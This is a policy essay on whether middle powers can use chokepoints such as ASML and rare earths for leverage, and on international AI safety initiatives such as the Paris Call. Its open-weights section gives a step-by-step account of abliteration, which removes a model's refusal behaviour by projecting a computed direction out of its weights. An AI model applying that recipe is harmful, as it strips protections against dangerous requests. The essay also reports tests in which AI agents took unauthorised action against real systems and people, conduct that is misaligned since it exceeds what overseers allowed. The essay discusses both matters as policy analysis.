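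Dylan thinks most of this was less impressive than it looks. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed in advance on the gap between the deal and the Dutch controls. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked the licences. The scale of the sales surprised the Dutch government too. One American official recalled that ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, had blamed his own government.

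Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule, which one former official described as a "pistol on the table", to compel cooperation from the start. Officials held back mainly because of President Biden's commitment to alliances, though some also feared that allies would design American parts out of their products. No former American official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had pushed harder or moved faster.

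This is good evidence that the Dutch chokepoint did not frighten Washington, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Former officials have little reason to admit that a small ally worried them, and they might not mention a threat that the Dutch never made. The fear that allies would design out American parts also applied to ASML, which could have done so, though it would have taken years. The Dutch probably gained several billion euros in sales from the delay, but they could not change the outcome.

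The post covers one negotiation and doesn't say how many people Dylan interviewed. All the talks took place under an administration that had promised to repair alliances. An American government less interested in its allies might have used the rule at once, and the Dutch might then have considered making a threat.

### A second dispute over ASML

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, will test some of this under a different administration. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, and Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) describes its reach over ASML as "unacceptable between partners".

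The Dutch have responded to a U.S. bill affecting ASML mainly by lobbying. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against the bill in Washington in the second week of December. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego has said that the bill is too broad and may have to wait until 2027. A delay would help ASML, but it would be poor evidence that the chokepoint gave the Dutch leverage, since Gallego still expects Congress to tighten restrictions on China.

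### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage over a leading power only if it meets three conditions:

- The leading power cannot easily replace the input.
- Losing the input would cost the leading power more than withholding it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough, in the same industry and in others, such as finance and defence.

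The second condition matches a more general result in *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), that the side better able to do without a trading relationship holds the power in it.

ASML clearly meets the first condition, and it comes closer to meeting the second than it appears to. It sells about 70 EUV machines a year at a little over €200 million each, which brings in about €15 billion. If the Dutch stopped deliveries for three months, ASML would lose less than €4 billion in sales, and it would recover most of that later because its customers have no other supplier. The MATCH Act could cost it up to about €8 billion, possibly every year. On these figures alone, a short embargo to stop the bill might be worth the risk.

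The threat fails on the third condition. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source for every EUV machine. If Washington blocked exports of the light source, ASML could not complete any EUV machines. ASML also makes these machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and relies on American chips and chip-design software. The United States could then extend its pressure to trade or defence, where the Netherlands depends on it even more.

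Timing also favours Washington. A halt in deliveries would hurt chipmakers slowly, because the machines they already have would keep running. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would hurt them sooner, but would also give them a strong reason to find another supplier.

### Why China's rare-earth controls worked

China showed in 2025 that a threat to withhold an input can change American policy. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. These magnets are used in car motors, aircraft and missiles. By May, Ford had shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in late May, then lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up the licences.

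On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed control over some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese material, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later, China suspended the new rules for a year. In return, the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods to 10% and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies' majority-owned subsidiaries.

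Other pressures also pushed Trump towards a deal, including China's refusal to buy American soybeans. But the United States gave up export controls in direct exchange for rare earths, and the Dutch never won a concession like that with ASML.

China met all three conditions. It refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* expects other countries to remain partly dependent on it for at least a decade. China also had little to lose by withholding them. Rare-earth magnets earned it about $3 billion in 2024, less than a thousandth of its exports, while ASML's sales that year equalled about 2.5% of Dutch GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) explains why a small industry can give a country so much leverage. A disruption does most harm when the good takes little labour to make but goes into industries that employ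 many people in the target country.

China could also withstand American retaliation. It endured American tariffs of 145% for a month, has a huge domestic market and does not rely on American troops for its defence. No middle power matches it on all three.

Even China's leverage will probably decline as China uses it. After China disrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

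Of the inputs that middle powers control, Japan's light-sensitive coatings most resemble rare earths. The industry that makes them is small, and chip factories use them up continuously. Most last less than a year in storage, so buyers cannot build large stocks. Cutting off supply could stop advanced chipmaking within months, sooner than cutting off deliveries of ASML's machines would. But Japan relies on the United States for its defence, so it would fail the third condition too.

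### Whether the suppliers could act together

Since no middle power meets all three conditions alone, some writers want middle powers to pool their inputs. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes a coalition that would use its chokepoints to secure access to frontier AI. The obvious members would be the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, home of TSMC.

Five members are few enough for a stable cartel, but cartel theory mostly describes sellers of the same product. If Chile cut its copper exports, Zambia could sell more. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, South Korea would lose, because Samsung and SK Hynix need those machines to make memory. An embargo by one member would therefore hurt the others. A second embargo would add little pressure on American companies, because a chip factory missing one essential input already cannot run.

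A coalition would help more with the third condition, by making retaliation more expensive. Suppose a policy is worth $12 billion to Washington, and Washington loses $5 billion in trade for each country it punishes for resisting. It would gain by punishing one or two countries, but punishing three would cost it $15 billion, so a united group of three could make it back down. Washington could respond by offering one member an exemption and punishing the other two, at a cost to itself of $10 billion.

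Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* notes that Washington prefers to negotiate with one capital at a time, and EU law leaves export licences to national governments. South Korea has accepted the kind of exemption that could split a coalition. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that these temporary exemptions bought South Korea time to adjust its investments. They also gave it a reason to avoid a confrontation. Washington has since replaced the open-ended permission with annual approvals.

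Private ownership is another obstacle. ASML, Samsung and Tokyo Electron answer to shareholders, who would bear the losses from a government-ordered embargo. A government can refuse an export licence, but it needs the company's knowledge to judge who would be hurt and how soon, and the Dutch government did not know how much ASML was selling to China. guywj's *The Limits of Leverage* raises the further worry that founders will avoid countries that use their companies in this way. It also notes that a middle power may have only one or two inputs to use, leaving it few options if the first threat fails.

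The potential members would also find it hard to defy the United States. It has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and it is Taiwan's main arms supplier. The Netherlands and Germany are its NATO allies. The members do not fully trust one another either, given that Japan tightened controls on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea as recently as 2019.

CoCom, the American-led system of allied export controls against the Soviet bloc, lasted for decades during the Cold War but did not prevent all prohibited sales. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), CoCom's list of controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. A coalition formed to restrict supplies to the United States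 would have the same problem, and it would lack the country that held CoCom together.

Washington needs its allies to control exports to China. Without threatening an embargo, they could agree on what to ask for in return, such as guaranteed access to American chips and models. Each ally would still have to reject better separate offers, and many of them have now joined a group that Washington leads.

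### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands signed on 24 June, hoping to keep its leading role in chips (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the next day.

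Pax Silica therefore includes many of the countries that a suppliers' coalition would need, as well as the buyer the coalition would bargain with. The declaration is not binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute finds no new semiconductor policies in it. The institute expects Pax Silica to divide countries into allies, which help build the supply chain, and clients, which only buy from it. In a shortage, allies would come first. That gives a supplier some reason to join, but the United States would decide who counted as an ally.

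Membership in Pax Silica has given the Dutch limited protection. Within five months of joining, they were fighting the MATCH Act, though the act came from Congress and Pax Silica is a State Department initiative.

A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026 would make membership of Pax Silica more demanding. It was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that membership could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

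The draft appeared to target the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in July, though the text did not name China. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. Reuters could not find out when Washington would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. By late August, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were resisting the pressure to choose. Both had joined the Chinese group and wanted closer ties with the United States (bne IntelliNews, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026).

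The wording could also cover a coalition of Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers, which would duplicate part of Pax Silica and exist to make demands of Washington. A joint research project would be easier to defend because its members could argue that it did not conflict with American aims. Even an unsent draft gives a cautious government a reason to ask Washington first.

### The case for investing in scarce inputs anyway

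Several researchers still think middle powers should invest in chokepoints. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest risk to middle powers.

Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in the Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints*, rate each technology by how much a country depends on it, how much it matters and whether the government can realistically do anything about it. They advise Britain, for example, to accept its dependence on American cloud companies because Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand. They also advise countries that control a chokepoint to keep it as a deterrent within a group of allies and avoid using it routinely.

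These arguments are compatible with Dylan's findings, because deterring a cut-off is easier than resisting a demand. The Dutch would have had to start a dispute with Washington to stop the controls on ASML, but to keep access to AI models they would only need Washington to believe that cutting them off wasn't worth the trouble.

The evidence that control of a scarce input gives a middle power leverage is mixed. The diffusion rule of January 2025 put all five main input suppliers in its top group, but that group also included New Zealand and Ireland, which suggests that trust mattered at least as much as supply. Controlling an input did not help in June 2026, when the order against Anthropic's models covered every foreign country. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries.

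It is also hard to create another ASML on purpose. The Dutch government helped set the company up in 1984, and public subsidies paid for about half of its early research. But its monopoly also depended on luck. The US Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, and Intel organised a consortium to continue the work. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, which left room for ASML. It then bought its main American rival in 2001, and the first phones with chips made on its EUV machines went on sale in 2019, 35 years after the company was founded. A government that started now might wait as long.

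Investing in a scarce input can pay off even if the government never dares to withhold it for leverage, because foreign chipmakers that need the input will keep buying it. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and it could charge much more for its machines as demand for AI chips grows.

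## What sovereign AI does to international cooperation on AI safety

Governments usually invest in chips, models and skilled staff for their own security or income, but these investments also affect whether states can agree on limits to dangerous AI. A national programme can add a competitor to the AI race and also train people to check leading companies' claims about their models.

### More developers and more places to inspect

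A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and each new developer near the frontier adds another such rival. Developers far behind add much less pressure. The finalists in South Korea's contest, for example, are too far behind to affect when Anthropic or OpenAI releases its models. Today's national programmes therefore probably do little to speed up the race, though a pooled project that caught up would speed it up.

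More developers would also make an agreement harder to keep. If each one independently had a 95% chance of honouring a limit in a given year, the chance that all of them did would be 90% with two developers, 77% with five and 60% with ten. A breach by a weak developer does less harm, so this calculation should include only developers close enough to the frontier to be dangerous.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The two countries would be the first members of the governing council. Other states with leverage over AI could join later, but the draft favors having few parties so that the council can react quickly. A middle power with its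 own frontier developer would have a stronger claim to a seat, but adding it would make the council slower.

National computing programmes also create more sites for inspectors to check. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If one of the EU's planned gigafactories had 75,000 chips that were no faster than this and reached 40% of peak speed in practice, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in 39 days. The gigafactories should be easier to inspect than fully private data centres, because public bodies will have contracts with all of them.

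### Testing models without building them

Britain has gone furthest in building expertise without a frontier developer of its own. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests leading American models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. In July 2026 the institute published an account of tests in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that it counted 19 such events in ten test runs. Two developers published similar accounts that month, which allowed outsiders to compare them.

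The institute also helps ministers question the companies. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. On 30 November, at his request, the institute published its own warning to him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain can use this knowledge only to persuade, whereas Chile, whose copper department did a similar job in the 1950s, could eventually use what it learned to take over the mines.

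In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, formed a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

How models are tested, and by whom, would matter a great deal if a treaty limited their capabilities. Even outside consultants could not settle OPEC+'s dispute over members' production capacity, because a higher estimate can mean a larger quota. An AI developer facing a limit would instead want its model to look less capable. Governments would do better to agree on the tests and who will run them before anyone knows which models exceed the limit.

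They would also need a tester that both Washington and Beijing trust. *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that technically capable states such as South Korea, Singapore and India could certify and audit AI systems when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims. Its precedent is drug regulation, in which officials approve medicines on trial evidence without always knowing how the medicines work. The role is promising, but South Korea relies on American troops and chips, so Beijing might not accept its verdict on an American model. A tester also needs access to the systems, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

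### Rules without force

Middle powers have written a lot about these risks, but little of it is binding. Schwab and colleagues searched 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026, for provisions in four areas. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of the areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

| Area | What jurisdictions have written | What is mostly missing |
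|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | At least one provision in 16 jurisdictions | A duty to send the result to a named authority, which fewer than a quarter of provisions include |
| Testing models | Public bodies that can evaluate them | Power to act on the results; outside the EU, no binding duty on a model's developer |
| Prohibitions | Nearly four times as many on uses as on capabilities | Rules that apply before anyone misuses a model |
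| Reporting serious incidents | Reporting channels borrowed from older regulations | Duties on the companies that build models |

The jurisdictions would also struggle to agree on which models a treaty covers. Seventeen have defined general-purpose AI or something close to it, but 15 of those rely on a written description of the model or its output. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable trigger, such as the amount of computing used in training, or let an authority designate a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, while California's threshold is ten times as high.

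Some countries have ambitious drafts. Kenya covers all four areas but has no binding law, though a Kenyan bill would put strict duties on developers. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and had nothing that met the study's tests.

The study records what the rules require, not how officials apply them. It leaves out national-security rules, many of which governments do not publish. Schwab and colleagues built their four areas partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU comes out best. The finding that testers lack power is still useful because governments can fix that on their own. For example, a government could refuse to buy any model for its hospitals or ministries until its own institute has tested it.

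### What a market or a scarce input can buy

A government with a large market can trade access to it for safety commitments. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce systemic risks if they want to sell in Europe.

Experts disagree about how much the EU's AI rules change what companies do outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe the case for doubt, which is that an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write the full risk documents only for Europeans, whereas companies responded to Europe's data-protection law by rebuilding their systems once and using them worldwide. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself and that altering a model for each market costs too much, so a company that signs the code ends up following it everywhere.

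The value of a market limits what its government can demand from AI companies. A company that earns $4 billion a year in profit in Europe would readily spend $50 million on documents to keep that profit. If a rule made it hold back each year's new model worldwide for two months, at a cost of $3 billion a month, it would lose less money by leaving Europe. More likely, it would release the model late in Europe and on time elsewhere, which would not make the rest of the world any safer. Europe can therefore get information and access for testers more easily than it can get a slower pace of development.

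Control of scarce inputs could in theory give middle powers more influence, since no developer can do without chips. But the Netherlands, which has the strongest chokepoint of any middle power, could not stop the US from restricting ASML's sales, and asking the US to slow its AI development would be a far larger demand. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes small groups of states that combine complementary strengths and so depend on one another more evenly. In chips that use light to carry data, for example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different part. Such a group might offer reliable supply in exchange for a role in safety testing. Liu also warns that restricting supply can backfire, as Japan's 2019 curbs on exports to South Korea did.

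### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list and dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also added "verification" to the areas where signatories want immediate results.

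Some of the promises are concrete. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public collection of tests. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

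Other promises have no deadlines and leave companies a lot of room. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories recognise the value of sharing incident alerts and of exploring whether a mechanism would help.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

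The Paris Call shows that a middle power can get two of the leading American developers to make public promises even when the US government doesn't sign. But a company that already works with the British institute gives up little by promising to support evaluation "as appropriate". A better test will be whether OpenAI or Anthropic publishes a result it would rather have kept private.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

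Britain wants a broader agreement. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government's announcement, gives four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
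- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The British budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the testing of frontier models, but the announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

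Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead the effort but needs both countries to join.

Britain has chosen to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore ask other countries for independent checks that British law does not yet require. Schwab and colleagues argue that states do not need to wait for a treaty to close gaps at home. Caution about going first is understandable, though, because ministers may not want to give American companies a reason to launch elsewhere, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Britain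 will have access to the most important AI capabilities, or on what terms.

### China's organisation and the risk of two standards

China has set up a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders and describes it as a way to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

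The founding agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese state agency's account mentions no tests or limits. Many members are probably attracted by the practical benefits. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, while the Paris Call offers them shared tests for models they may not be able to afford.

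If two groups used different tests, companies that sell in both would face higher costs, and a developer whose model failed one group's tests could sell it in the other. Restrictions on supply could deepen the split, because a government that finds American chips harder to get has one more reason to work with China. Indonesia and Brazil joined China's organisation in July, and the new US chip licensing rule covered both countries in November.

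| Initiative | Who takes part | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India; not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | General principles |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding states, led by China | Training, cooperation and governance | No known limits on models; no United States |
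| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies a day after the launch | Testing, shutdown and incident alerts | No limits or deadlines; no United States or China |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | The G20, if it agrees | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Nobody has agreed to it yet |

The February 2025 figures come from The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Far more countries signed those principles than signed the more specific Paris Call 21 months later. The two groups of states could still share test methods without a common treaty, since a good test for dangerous hacking ability works the same way in Shanghai and London.

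### Open weights and removable safeguards

Many national AI programmes depend on open-weight models, and some publish their own. This helps with safety in one way, because any government can download such a model and test it without asking the developer. Nobody can switch off the downloaded copies from abroad, but this also means that a developer that finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall them. By contrast, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours in June 2026.

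Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal often depends largely on one pattern in the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. To find the pattern, someone with the weights runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the numbers for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector r. Replacing each weight matrix W that feeds into those numbers with W − r rᵀW stops the model from producing the pattern. The altered model refuses much less often and keeps most of its other abilities, and the change requires no new training.

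The Paris Call mentions this technique, known as abliteration, by name. Developers who signed acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they do not say how. Their promise to build in ways to shut models down covers only operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

Middle powers add little to this danger at present, because Chinese models stronger than theirs are already free to download. A pooled European or Asian project would change this if it published weights near the frontier. Before publishing, it could test each model with the safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it, and keep the weights private if the model was too dangerous.

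Open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by about half a year. A state that can test the closed models when they appear therefore has that long to repair its own systems before criminals may be able to download models with similar abilities.

### Should middle powers press for limits?

Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, published a plan in 2025 for middle powers to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Members of a coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would impose sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. They would act together so that any retaliation fell on all of them. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, as if under armed attack.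 The researchers hope that each superpower would eventually see joining as a way to hurt its rival.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and Britain together could only just meet the first condition, and they have only about 6% of the world's people. Adding India would satisfy both conditions. Without India, the coalition would need many other populous countries, and Indonesia and Brazil have already joined China's organisation. The nine governments on the Paris Call's list of 10 November have roughly 14% of world output and 4% of the population, and the text they signed was voluntary and much milder.

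In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues for such a ban on the grounds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A broader campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks for international limits on unacceptable AI risks and has the support of more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

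In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that these campaigns misjudge what states without frontier developers can do. Governments have repeatedly delayed the EU's AI Act, and he expects that a company that finds the law too burdensome will ask the American government for help. In his view, foreign rules work best when technical officials agree on them quietly, as happened with data protection, but everybody is now watching AI. He sees no way Washington would let another country decide how it develops AI, and European governments have to fear retaliation if they try.

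Leicht also thinks pressing for limits does harm. American opponents can dismiss AI regulation as European, and middle-power governments stop listening to advisers who seem to put a global mission ahead of the national interest. As an example, he cites safety advocates who hesitate over new European data centres, some because they worry about adding another competitor to the race. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for admitting how much force its plan would take, but calls the plan an all-in strategy that has no way out and offers large rewards to any member that defects.

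Leicht thinks middle powers should focus on defending against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, protecting workers' incomes, and avoiding wars that the uneven spread of AI might start. He accepts that if these policies made a country strong enough, it might influence AI development again.

A coalition embargo would need far more unity than the suppliers of chipmaking inputs have shown. But there is less evidence to support the fear of losing access. The Dutch argued with Washington for years over ASML, and the diffusion rule still gave them preferential access to chips. Asking for safety tests is much less provocative than an embargo, and British testers have worked closely with American companies.

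Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but they think these states can develop supporting measures such as common definitions, incident reports and testing bodies. A hospital system that learns quickly about a dangerous model can protect itself even if, as Leicht might object, nobody ever signs such a treaty.

### A shared developer built for safety

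Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the annual International AI Safety Report, wants middle powers to build AI as well as regulate it. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a plan he wrote with other researchers for mid-sized economies to develop frontier AI together. In the plan, the researchers warn that countries without advanced models or the hardware to train them face a choice between "dependence and weakness". Bengio has also urged Canada to build and regulate AI with like-minded democracies, according to The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*.

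Bengio launched the Montreal non-profit research group LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could also check other systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February that Canada had signed a letter of intent to back the group, which planned to grow to more than 200 staff. LawZero endorsed the Paris Call in November, so Bengio is pursuing both outside testing and a safer developer.

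A safety-focused laboratory would ease some of the worry about racing, because its researchers could share their methods with competitors and would not need to release a product before them. But they would need models close to the frontier to show that the approach works on the most capable systems, and middle powers' combined budgets are too small for that. Members that paid billions would also want returns, and might press the laboratory to make its system take actions as well as make predictions. If the laboratory reached the frontier, it would add one more party to any agreement.

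Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends that they instead build factories, robots and batteries, which become more valuable as AI improves, and then work to ensure that a future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. LawZero's narrower aim of building a check on other companies' models may be a better use of a small budget, since a working check would be useful even to a country that never trained a large model.

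Some Canadian officials and advocates also want Canada to lead a coalition of regulators. At a closed discussion in the British High Commission in Ottawa, policy experts argued that middle powers should shape common guardrails, and some feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

### Whether it takes a crisis

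Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis, because only then do the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. Oil importers fit this pattern, since they created the International Energy Agency only when the 1973 embargo forced them to. Britain has already had a smaller shock, as Burnham says there is evidence that AI assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November 2026.

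The United States, also an oil importer, helped lead the new agency. In AI, it sells what other countries are short of, so another cut-off of foreign users would not by itself lead Washington to cooperate. A dangerous model might, because American banks and hospitals are exposed to the same attacks as those in other countries.

The importers also agreed in advance how large a shortage would trigger sharing. Governments could likewise agree which AI incidents require an alert, who must receive it and within how many hours. Such a limited agreement would not require a treaty on superintelligence, and no signatory would need to have a frontier developer.
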